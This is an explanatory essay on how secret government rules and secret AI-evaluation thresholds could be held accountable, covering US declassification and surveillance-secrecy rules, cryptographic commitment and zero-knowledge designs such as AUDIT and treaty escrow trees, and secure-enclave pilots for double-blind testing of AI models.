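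In fiscal 2024, the panel decided 14 appeals involving 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on seven, so it overruled the agency at least partly on 79% of the documents. People probably appeal the refusals that look weakest, so this isn't the error rate for all classified documents. But an agency had already reviewed these documents, or been asked to, and had not fully released them. One set from the Kennedy Library, about US involvement in Laos in 1961, had been entirely secret, and the panel released all of it.

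The panel is far too slow to correct many such decisions. About 1,200 appeals were waiting at the time of the report. During the year, the panel received 34 new appeals, decided 14 and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn. At that rate, it would need about 50 years to clear the queue. The appeal about Laos has a case number from 2014.

ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes more than half of the queue to agencies that missed a deadline. The August rules let the panel send these cases back, giving an agency another year if it missed its one-year limit and another 180 days if it ignored an internal appeal. They also require agencies to apply the panel's rulings to similar information, which could settle many appeals at once. However, a document is not automatically released if the agency misses the second deadline, so the agency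 can still keep it secret by doing nothing.

### How automatic it is

Agencies review millions of pages before the deadline and hold back more than half. In fiscal 2014, they reviewed 64.6 million pages and declassified 27.8 million (infoDOCKET, *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, 2015). In fiscal 2016, they reviewed 102.2 million and declassified 43.9 million (infoDOCKET, *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, 2017). The share declassified was 43% in both years. These totals combine automatic declassification with two other kinds of review, so they do not give the exact rate at 25 years.

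The fiscal 2024 report gives staff numbers instead of page counts. Agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working on declassification, including 390 on automatic declassification and 539 on freedom-of-information requests. Without page counts, outsiders can't tell whether the system has improved since 2016, though there are some signs that it is getting faster. The State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024. Since June 8, 2026, it has also let other agencies release most of its information from 2006 or earlier without asking it first, according to another ISOO notice (2026).

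The declassification dates on documents are also sometimes wrong. ISOO's inspectors examined 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34%, including wrong periods of secrecy. They also reviewed nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and for how long. Eight had defects, including one that did not properly specify when secrecy should end. A sample from five agencies can't represent the whole government, but it shows why someone needs to check a release date when an official sets it.

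### Surveillance opinions and gag orders

In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress chose shorter intervals for two kinds of surveillance secret. The first is the case law of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence surveillance and usually hears only the government's side. Whenever the court interprets the law in a significant way, the Director of National Intelligence must review the opinion for release and publish as much of it as practicable. If national security prevents this, the government must at least publish a summary.

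Some opinions have been published quickly under this scheme. In April 2016, the government published a redacted version of a November 2015 opinion on the surveillance of foreigners' communications. It took only 15 days to publish an opinion dated April 26, 2017, which criticised the NSA for improper searches. A 2024 amendment allows 180 days for each review but counts them from the start of the review, not the date of the opinion, so officials can gain time by starting late.

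The second kind of secret is the gag order on a national security letter, which the FBI uses to demand customer records from a phone or internet company without a judge's approval. The FBI's procedures, adopted in November 2015, require it to review each gag three years after it opened the full investigation and again when it closes the case. It must lift the gag if the facts no longer justify it. Yahoo published three such letters in June 2016 after the FBI lifted their gags. But if the FBI sends a letter in the fourth year of an investigation, it only has to review the gag when the case closes, which may be many years later.

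A company can object to the gag without waiting for the review, and the government then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold it. The government also publishes annual statistics on these powers, most recently in April 2026, as Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* describes. The statistics can show how common secret letters are, but not whether any particular gag is justified.

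### Classified criteria for AI

President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex. The White House (2024) described the annex in one sentence, as covering further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. It didn't reveal there whether the annex contained any tests or thresholds. Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 rescinded and replaced Biden's (Small Wars Journal, *Speed Over Caution*, 2026), but replacing a policy does not by itself declassify it. Under the general rules, the annex could stay secret until the end of 2049, or longer with an exemption.

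Three days earlier, Trump had signed a clearer example. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) tells several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

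The White House said on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished, but did not publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the testing metrics and starting date were also undisclosed. The White House would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). As of September 10, it had still not released the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

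The June order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. The threshold is probably classified too, since that process produces it. But the order doesn't require secrecy for the framework, which sets out how companies and the government are to work together. Publishing the framework would let outsiders see what a company gains or risks by taking part, and it wouldn't have to reveal any test questions.

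*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on September 3 that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies for the records. The government soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest, and that the first page showed little more than the names of two White House technology officials. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer in the case, called this kind of secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The lawsuit got an answer much faster than the declassification appeals panel would have, but the answer revealed little.

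Marcus describes the framework as a way of deciding which models can be released. The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance, so formally a developer can ignore the NSA's verdict. But a company that wants government contracts or early access for its partners may not feel free to ignore it. The more the verdict matters in practice, the stronger the case for letting outsiders check it.

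The government has good reasons to classify parts of such a test. The tasks may involve unpatched flaws or reveal what the NSA itself can do. A published threshold could also help a developer keep a model just below it. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because developers can ask for a determination while a model is still under development and the order sets no limit on how often. A company could submit weaker and weaker versions until one fell outside the definition.

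### A 25-year term for a five-month model

The June order sets no release date for the benchmark or the threshold, so the 2009 rules apply. If the NSA settled on a threshold in August 2026, it would be released in August 2036 under the 10-year default, or in 2051 under the longest ordinary period. ISOO's list also lets the NSA exempt information about weaknesses in security systems from automatic declassification at 25 years and again at 50, so some test tasks could stay classified until the end of 2101. The NSA can seek a still longer exemption for information that would impair code-making and code-breaking. The threshold alone would be much harder to fit into any of these categories than the tasks would.

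Frontier models stay current for months. Claude Mythos Preview was new in April 2026, and by September Anthropic had published a safety report for Mythos 5.1. If a new model appeared every five months, there would be 24 in 10 years and 60 in 25. A historian in 2051 could learn whether the NSA had applied its threshold to a model from 2026, but too late to improve how the agency judged current models. Even the appeals panel is too slow, because a requester whose agency never replies must wait a year before appealing, and two newer models would have appeared by then.

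The NSA could shorten this delay under the existing rules. The 2009 order lets a classifier name an event instead of a date for declassification, so the NSA could have each threshold declassified automatically when a new one replaces it, or on a fixed date if that comes first. It could set a later date for the tasks.

The three US schemes differ most in what happens when officials do nothing:

| | Classified records | Surveillance court opinions | FBI gag orders |
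|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the timetable | The classifier, within limits set by the President | Congress | The FBI, because Congress required a procedure |
| If officials do nothing | Permanent records open after 25 years | The opinion stays secret | The gag continues |
| Who may extend the secrecy | The agency, with the panel's approval | The Director of National Intelligence, if the public gets a summary | The FBI |
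| Who hears an objection | The panel, then the President | No special body | A federal court |

The 25-year rule has the best default because an agency that wants more time must ask for it and give reasons. The order applies the same principle when the National Declassification Center, which coordinates these reviews, refers a record to a second agency because it contains that agency's information. If the second agency gives no final answer within a year, its claim to secrecy lapses. Requests for early release have no such rule, and in more than half of the cases in the panel's queue, an agency missed its deadline. A release date for AI criteria should therefore take effect unless someone outside the agency or company agrees to postpone it.

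Such a reviewer would also need a broader task than the appeals panel, which decides whether disclosure would harm national security, not whether a secret rule was sensible or whether officials followed it. An eventual release could help answer both of those questions, and the date and the classifier's identity on the document would help show whether the NSA had set its threshold before testing a particular model. But the date would come from the government's own files, and an official could have changed the number before its release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". As a modest first step, the NSA could publish a salted hash of the threshold on the day it is adopted, which would let anyone check in 2036 or 2051 that the released number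 was the original one.

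## Cryptographic designs for secret court orders and secret laws

Publishing a hash of the NSA's threshold would not show whether the agency was following it. Cryptographers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked on the same problem in surveillance law, where officials act under orders, and sometimes whole bodies of rules, that the public can't read. They combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that outsiders can check each official action against the rule while the rule stays secret.

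### Proving obedience to a secret law

In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) ask how the public could know that an agency obeys classified rules. Their main example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In their design, the court decides what the agencies may do, the agencies act and keep records, and the public checks the records without seeing their contents.

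The agency posts a commitment to each record on a blockchain, a transparency log that many computers maintain together. It also posts a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden record x obeys the hidden rule R. If c_R and c_x are commitments to R and x, the agency proves that the committed values satisfy R(x) = "permitted". Suppose the secret rule limits a search of someone's messages to 90 days, and a particular search lasted 60. The public learns that the agency recorded an action by a certain date and that the action complied with the rule, but not who the target was, how long the search lasted or what the limit is.

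The design prevents an agency from back-dating a record and makes it accountable for any record it deletes. In one variant, an agency that breaks a rule has to pay a fee based on the record's contents, which stay private. The records and rules would be safe even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. This matters because anyone can copy a public ledger now and try to break its cryptography in thirty years.

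The public learns nothing from the proofs about whether R is a good rule. If R permits everything, every record passes, and the proofs look the same as those for a strict rule. Goldwasser and Park begin with a passage from Kafka. Its narrator is convinced that the nobles administer their secret laws scrupulously, but finds it painful to live under laws he doesn't know. A proof would give him evidence for what he already believes, but he still wouldn't know the laws.

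*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) argues instead that procedures for bulk surveillance must be unclassified public law, which all citizens can read and challenge, though agencies may hide details of a particular investigation. Under the same principle, an AI developer would have to publish how it scores a model and decides what to do, but could keep the test questions secret. Publishing these rules seems the better starting point where possible, and Goldwasser and Park's method is most useful for whatever must still stay secret.

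### Sealed orders on a public ledger

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a system called AUDIT for ordinary criminal investigations, where the law is public but the court orders are secret. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement for data on 57,392 accounts. Many such requests rely on a judge's order. Judges often seal these orders, hiding them from the public for a time, and forbid the company to tell its customer.

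Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that the courts forget many of these seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. The target can't appeal against an order they don't know about, and neither the company nor the agency has much reason to. Smith proposed that every sealed order have a public cover sheet giving such details as the kind of data, the suspected crime and the length of the seal. AUDIT adds cryptography to his idea:

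1. An agency asks a judge for data from, say, one email account. The judge approves the request, seals the order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, with the date on which the seal expires. The court can add as much of Smith's cover sheet as it considers safe.
2. The agency sends its request to the email company. It also posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order.
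3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request it received with the agency's commitment. It then hands over the data, and posts a commitment to what it sent and a proof that this was within the order.
4. Anyone can check the proofs. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the order.

Frankle and colleagues assume that judges may be forgetful but courts otherwise follow the procedure, while agencies and companies may cheat. They had in mind a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016, accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With AUDIT, a forged order would have no judge's commitment on the ledger, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof for it.

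A proof that a request matches a particular order reveals which order it was, and so perhaps which judge approved it and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of a large group of orders, such as all those from the past month. Even a commitment alone can reveal too much in a district with few orders, where a criminal gang might guess why the local judge has posted a commitment. To prevent this, a regional court could post it on the judge's behalf, or the judge could sign as an unnamed member of a group of judges.

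### Totals without pooled files

The public also needs to know how much surveillance there is overall, and no single court has all the figures. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing it to each other.

Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 12, and three appeal courts need to find the total. The first judge splits 7 into three numbers that look random, such as 412, 805 and 790. These add up to 2,007, which counts as 7 because everyone has agreed to keep only the last three digits of any sum. The second judge splits 12 into 333, 268 and 411, which add up to 1,012. Each judge sends one number to each appeal court. The first court adds 412 and 333 to get 745, the second gets 73 (from 1,073), and the third gets 201 (from 1,201). The courts publish these three sums, which add up to 1,019, and the last three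 digits give the total of 19. Even if two of the appeal courts compared everything the judges sent them, they would learn nothing about either judge's figure beyond what the total reveals.

AUDIT would use the twelve existing regional appeal courts, and the judges' figures would stay secret as long as at least one court was honest and nobody had broken into its server. The courts could also count how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google data. Such counts are slower than sums because the servers have to exchange several rounds of disguised messages.

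Frankle and colleagues built a prototype of the proofs and the statistics, and tested it at roughly the scale of the federal judiciary, which has about 900 judges:

| Task | Size of test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Total, with every judge taking part throughout | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Total, with twelve appeal courts doing the work | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Making one proof | Records of 16 to 1,232 bytes | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
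| Checking that a request matches a given order | Largest record | A few thousandths of a second |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders | Largest record | About a third of a second |

Each proof was 287 bytes, so storing them would take very little space. Counting the judges above a cut-off took tens of minutes in the larger tests, which would be acceptable for a report published once or twice a year.

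These times are somewhat optimistic. The team ran all the "courts" as separate processes on a single computer, with random data, and started timing the 20 seconds only after the appeal courts had received the judges' numbers. Real courts would also face network delays and broken connections. Still, the margin is so large that speed is unlikely to prevent a court from using the system.

The proofs also need a one-off setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could later forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and bodies from other branches of government, carry out the setup jointly by MPC. The proofs are then sound if at least one participant destroys its share of the secret numbers. An industry scheme for AI would need a similar group, which should include someone who wants to catch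 developers cheating.

### When a judge refuses

When someone asks to see an order, the judge can open the commitment or refuse without giving a reason. But the refusal "itself will be made known", according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

A visible refusal to unseal an order is a form of accountability because it gives the public something definite to contest. At present, a forgotten order may sit in a courthouse file that nobody outside knows about. AUDIT's ledger would list the order from the start with the date its seal expires, so the public could see that it was overdue even if the court said nothing. A reporter could ask for it by number, count the overdue entries in each district and find out which courts refuse most often. If a judge did unseal the order, the commitment would prevent the court from substituting a milder version.

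This works less well if the judges sign anonymously. Readers could still count the overdue orders, but they would not know which judge to ask about them. A court that wanted both anonymity and accountability would have to name an office responsible for all the judges' orders.

Somebody also has to be able to act on a refusal. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, makes this point about Certificate Transparency, a widely used public log of the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website. Anyone can watch the log, but in practice only the browser makers can punish a company that issues bad certificates, by rejecting its certificates, which can put it out of business. Frankle and colleagues leave punishment to the legal system, so under AUDIT a judge who refuses might face only bad publicity. A regulator of AI could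 go further by treating an unopened commitment as a failed test.

No court appears to have adopted AUDIT. MIT News reported in 2018 that the team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges. Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea once the proof of concept "becomes reality". Courts across the country, and every agency and company involved, would have had to change their procedures, and the courts would have exposed orders they had forgotten to unseal. Browser makers could impose Certificate Transparency on certificate authorities, which needed their approval, but nobody has similar power over the federal courts.

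### A tree of hashes for North Korea

AUDIT commits to one document at a time. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) shows how a state could commit to a long list at once and reveal it entry by entry. The paper addresses talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, in which the United States wanted a complete list of sites before it made concessions, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would serve as a target map if the talks failed. With the escrow, North Korea would hand over a single hash of the whole list and reveal individual sites as the talks progressed.

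The method uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. A small example is easy to work by hand with a toy hash function: multiply the first number by 3 and the second by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. Suppose there are four sites. North Korea hashes the number of missiles at each site together with a salt:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 12 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
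| Salt | 41 | 85 | 29 | 69 |
| Hash | 23 | 95 | 18 | 43 |

For Site 4, 3 × 20 + 7 × 69 = 543, which becomes 43. North Korea then hashes the results in pairs. Sites 1 and 2 give 3 × 23 + 7 × 95 = 734, which becomes 34. Sites 3 and 4 give 3 × 18 + 7 × 43 = 355, which becomes 55. Hashing 34 and 55 together gives 3 × 34 + 7 × 55 = 487, which becomes 87. North Korea publishes only this top value, 87.

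To open Site 4, it reveals the 20 missiles, the salt 69 and two other hashes, 18 for Site 3 and 34 for Sites 1 and 2. An inspector calculates 43 from the missiles and the salt, then 55 from 43 and 18, then 87 from 55 and 34. The result matches the published value, so Site 4 was on the original list with 20 missiles. The inspector has learned nothing about the other three sites, since 18 could stand for any number of missiles with a suitable salt.

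If North Korea claimed 15 missiles with the same salt, the inspector would get 52 at the top instead of 87. But the toy function is too weak for real use, because North Korea could claim 15 missiles with a salt of 14 and the inspector would get 87 again. With a real hash function, finding such a substitute salt is infeasible. Philippe and colleagues also suggest that each side propose a hash function it trusts, and that the two sides combine these functions so that the result is secure if either function is.

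A dishonest state might leave a site off the list. To deal with this, Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map of North Korea, with points one minute of latitude or longitude apart. The tree has an entry for each of the 151,200 points, although North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 relevant sites. Each of the remaining entries is a commitment to "nothing here". If American satellites spot something suspicious, the United States names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry or otherwise prove whether the site is on the list. If the site is listed, inspectors can visit it later as planned; otherwise, North Korea has to accept a special inspection. The tree is 18 levels deep, so opening an entry takes 18 extra hashes, or 576 bytes if each hash has 256 bits.

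An entry can also have several layers. North Korea might first reveal a site's location and type, then open a second commitment containing the number of warheads just before an inspection. Each entry also includes a random number from the inspectors. Unlike a timestamp, this shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

A state that chooses the order in which its entries are opened can delay the discovery of false ones. Suppose 15 of North Korea's 150 declared sites have false inventories. Ten random inspections have about a 66% chance of finding at least one, but if North Korea chooses the order, it can leave those 15 until last. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes that a state declare its missile silos in encrypted form, then show satellites empty silos selected by a public random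 number generator. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, so that a state could show its warheads comply with a treaty's limits without revealing sensitive details about them.

### A secret AI threshold in place of a court order

The same roles can be assigned in the case of the developer that set a secret threshold of 60% on a virology test and released a model that scored 57%. An outside body that approves the threshold would play the judge. The developer would play the agency, because it wants to do something the rule restricts. An independent tester would play the company, because it holds the evidence. At present, a developer often fills all three roles, and then nobody else could notice if it posted something false.

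The outside body posts c₁, a commitment to the threshold t, labelled with the developer's name, the type of test and an opening date. The tester runs the test and posts c₂, a commitment to the score s. Both give the developer the number they committed to and its salt. The developer then releases the model without stronger safeguards and posts a proof of this statement:

"I know t, s, r₁ and r₂ such that H(t, r₁) = c₁, H(s, r₂) = c₂ and s < t."

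The public learns that the committed score was below the committed threshold, but doesn't learn either number. Frankle and colleagues tested only proofs that two hidden texts were equal, but they list "less than" as a useful extension. It should take little more computation, since comparing two small numbers is easy compared with computing two hashes. The proof doesn't cover how the model answered the questions, so the public has to trust the tester for the score. Covering that step would require proving that the neural network's calculations were done correctly, which is much harder.

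A proof that a model's score is below a committed threshold must refer to the one commitment labelled for that test. In AUDIT, an agency can prove that its request matches one of many orders. If a developer could similarly prove that its score was below one of the thresholds on a list, the score would only have to be below the highest one. A company with a 60% limit for virology and a 90% limit for an easier test could then release a model that scored 80% on virology.

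Proofs can also give outsiders some information about the rule itself. When a developer replaces a threshold, it could prove that the new one is no higher than the old one on the same test. If Google DeepMind's alert threshold is a number on a fixed test, outsiders could learn this way whether the company's 2025 revision loosened it. A developer could also prove that its threshold is at most 70%. For an expert who considers any higher figure reckless, that would at least partly answer whether the threshold is adequate.

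A hash tree would help a developer with many criteria. Like the grid over North Korea, it could have one entry for each combination of model and hazard, marked "no criterion" where none exists. A developer that had no threshold for a model's help with chemical weapons could not later claim that it had one. It also could not commit to a hundred thresholds for the same combination and later open the one that suited it, because each combination has only one place in the tree.

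MPC is less useful here. Developers could use it to count how many of their models had crossed a secret threshold. But MPC guarantees only that participants learn nothing beyond their own data and the result, and so few companies build the most advanced models that the result could reveal a lot. If five companies each entered one model and the total was five, everyone would know that all five models had crossed the threshold. If the total was one, the company whose model had crossed would know that none of its competitors' models had.

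### False entries, missing entries and vague rules

All these proofs cover only the data that someone entered. If the tester received a weakened version of the model, or typed 57 instead of 75, the proof that s < t would still be valid. Hicks objects that such systems let the public verify the outputs but not the inputs, so they rely on the honesty of the people with the most opportunity to cheat.

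AUDIT partly addresses this by letting each party see some of what the others do. If an agency commits to one request and sends another, the company can tell the judge. Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues doubted in *SAMPL* (2019) that companies would report this, since they might fear retaliation. They cite a Justice Department report which found that phone company employees had given the FBI customer records in response to only spoken or emailed requests. An AI tester hired by the developer might be just as reluctant.

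AUDIT lets an agency prove that the account in its request is the one the judge approved. Panwar and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they also object that AUDIT proves only knowledge of the court's order, not compliance with it. But unless the prototype's proofs also compared dates, they would not catch an agency that asked for two years of that account's email when the order covered one month.

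SAMPL therefore puts an independent "enforcer" between the agency and the company. All requests and replies pass through the enforcer, which checks the dates and a pseudonym for the target but can't read the emails. For an AI test, such an intermediary could deliver the model to the tester and confirm that the same version went on sale. The enforcer has to be honest, and Panwar and colleagues concede that it can't easily stop an agency and a company from dealing with each other directly.

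Actions that nobody logs are the hardest to catch. If the agency and the company collude and post nothing, the ledger has no record of what they did. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge, who should ask for the matching ledger entries when prosecutors use the data. Intelligence surveillance lacks this check because much of the data never reaches a public court. Similarly, an AI regulator could refuse to let a model go on sale without a complete set of entries, but that check would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

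A zero-knowledge system offers little help in working out what happened after a violation comes to light because, as Hicks says, it is designed to reveal almost nothing beyond the proof. His example is the British Post Office, which made branch managers repay shortfalls reported by its faulty Horizon accounting software and prosecuted some of them. The courts presumed that computer evidence was reliable. A proof that Horizon had run exactly as programmed would have made things worse for the managers, because the faults were in the program. Many of them had to sue together before they could force disclosures about those faults. Hicks prefers logs that auditors can read in full, even though this weakens secrecy. A developer that relies on proofs should also keep the questions, answers and scoring notes for an auditor or a court to examine if something goes wrong.

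A proof also requires a rule that a computer can evaluate, such as "the score is below 60%" rather than "the model does not significantly increase the risk of severe harm". Hicks notes that many clauses of the EU's data protection law need interpretation and can't be turned into logic. If a panel makes the decision, as at Google DeepMind, the developer could prove only that enough members had signed it in time. Developers might replace a sensible but vague rule with a crude number because the number is easier to prove things about. It would be better to keep the panel's judgement, commit to its written reasons on the day of the decision, and use proofs only for the parts that are already arithmetic.

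## Running a secret test on a secret model inside a secure enclave

A zero-knowledge proof about a hidden score can't show that the tester recorded the score correctly. A secure enclave can provide that evidence, because the chip that runs the test also signs the result.

Without an enclave, one side usually has to take a risk. Evaluators who test a model through the company's ordinary interface send their questions in plain text and must rely on a contract or a promise that the company won't keep logs. Alternatively, the company can give evaluators the model's weights, which would be very valuable to a thief. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

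### From boot to published score

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure for such tests. An auditor writes the test and agrees its code and questions with a regulator, but the developer never sees them. The test then runs as follows:

1. The enclave boots from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts it.
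2. The chip signs an attestation that contains a hash of the software it loaded and the new public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published image. If both are right, the developer encrypts the model and uploads it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes both. It runs the test in a sandbox, a compartment that stops the model and the test code from tampering with the rest of the software.
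5. A single aggregate result comes out, such as "51.4% correct". A signed statement linking it to the hashes of the model and the test goes to a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down.
6. Later, another enclave serves the model to users. It fetches the log entry, hashes the model that the developer loads, and stops if the hash is wrong. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, its test result, the user's prompt and the reply. A user who gets a dangerous answer can show this statement to a regulator.

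Each chip signs with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The person checking an attestation also sends a random number for the chip to include. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* explains, this prevents anyone from passing off an old attestation as new.

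The hash in an attestation shows only that some particular program is running. To learn which one, an outsider has to build the program from its public source code and get the same hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The lowest layer of software on the chip is closed-source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

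The log entry includes a hash of the test, so readers can see whether two models received the same test. If the auditor published that hash before the developer finished the model, readers also know that nobody adjusted the questions to suit that model.

Schnabl and colleagues describe a signed statement that covers the two hashes and the result, but their printed pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately. This is presumably a mistake. If a system were built exactly as printed, someone could replace the result and the signature would still be valid.

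### What the prototype cost

The team built a prototype on Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves, which ran the model on CPUs instead of the GPUs that normally run large models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: XSum (summarizing news articles), ToxicChat (prompts meant to provoke toxic replies) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). For comparison, the team ran the same tests without an enclave, and on a GPU with 16-bit weights.

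| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost of the enclave as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but the prices in its table give a ratio of about 48 ($5.80 to $0.12). The 21.7 figure compares the GPU with four cores without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). Running without a GPU therefore multiplied the price by about 22, and adding the enclave multiplied it by only another 2.2, because the enclave needed a larger rented machine and could use only half of the cores.

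A short test is affordable even though the enclave costs 48 times as much as the GPU. If a model writes 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on each of 500 questions, the 5 million tokens would cost $290 in the enclave and $6 on the GPU at the prototype's prices. The delay is a bigger problem, since the enclave would need 31 days and the GPU about seven hours. The auditor could save time by splitting the questions among many enclaves, but a larger model would not fit in any of them.

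Compression matters more for safety than the price does. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, against 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. A requirement to add safeguards at 55% would have applied to the full model but not the compressed one. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that an enclave derived the compressed model from the full one. That statement doesn't show that the two behave alike, and testing the compressed model for dangerous abilities is likely to make the deployed model look safer than it is.

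Much of the gap came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Excluding them raises the compressed model's score from 51.4% to 57.4%, which implies that about one answer in ten was unreadable. The model would therefore fall below a 55% threshold if unreadable answers counted as wrong, and above it if they were excluded. An enclave helps because the rule for unreadable answers is part of the hashed test code, so nobody can change it after seeing the score.

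### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined has tried the same idea with real organisations. Its PySyft software lets one organisation propose a calculation on another's private data, and runs it only after everyone concerned has approved the code. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes an early trial in which outsiders checked a private training dataset held by the research group EleutherAI for dangerous knowledge about certain biological agents, without being able to read the data.

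In 2024, OpenMined added a secure enclave in a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used anything secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. Each side also prepared a mock version with invented contents so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real files. The test ran in Microsoft's cloud on an Nvidia H100, the first GPU with confidential computing, which is Nvidia's name for running the GPU as part of an enclave.

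The software treated the weights and the five rows as secret and sent the result only to the researcher who started the test. The model's structure stayed fully visible, which a company would not accept for its best models. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

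The first pilots with real secrets followed in the summer of 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in a family that was by then over a year old. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had launched that January. AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime that no model had ever processed. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In a second pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore.

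Both tests ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff graded them, so the grades depended on AVERI's judgement, and the enclave didn't produce the kind of signed score Schnabl and colleagues want in a public log.

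MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free model usage from several, including Google DeepMind. The pilots showed that two organisations would trust an enclave with real secrets, but the public still doesn't know how safe the model was or what score would have counted as a failure.

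GPU enclaves remove most of the extra computing cost. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, though this figure comes from Nvidia, not the pilot. At that rate, the $0.12 in Schnabl's table would become about $0.13. The main costs are now legal agreements and code review. The pilots' organisers hope eventually to make checking an enclave as simple as looking for the lock icon in a browser.

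### Code that the other side can't read

An enclave by itself protects a customer from the owner of the machine. Two customers who share one enclave also need to know what each other's code will do. If both can read all the code, they can approve it. But a developer may consider the code that runs its model a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers.

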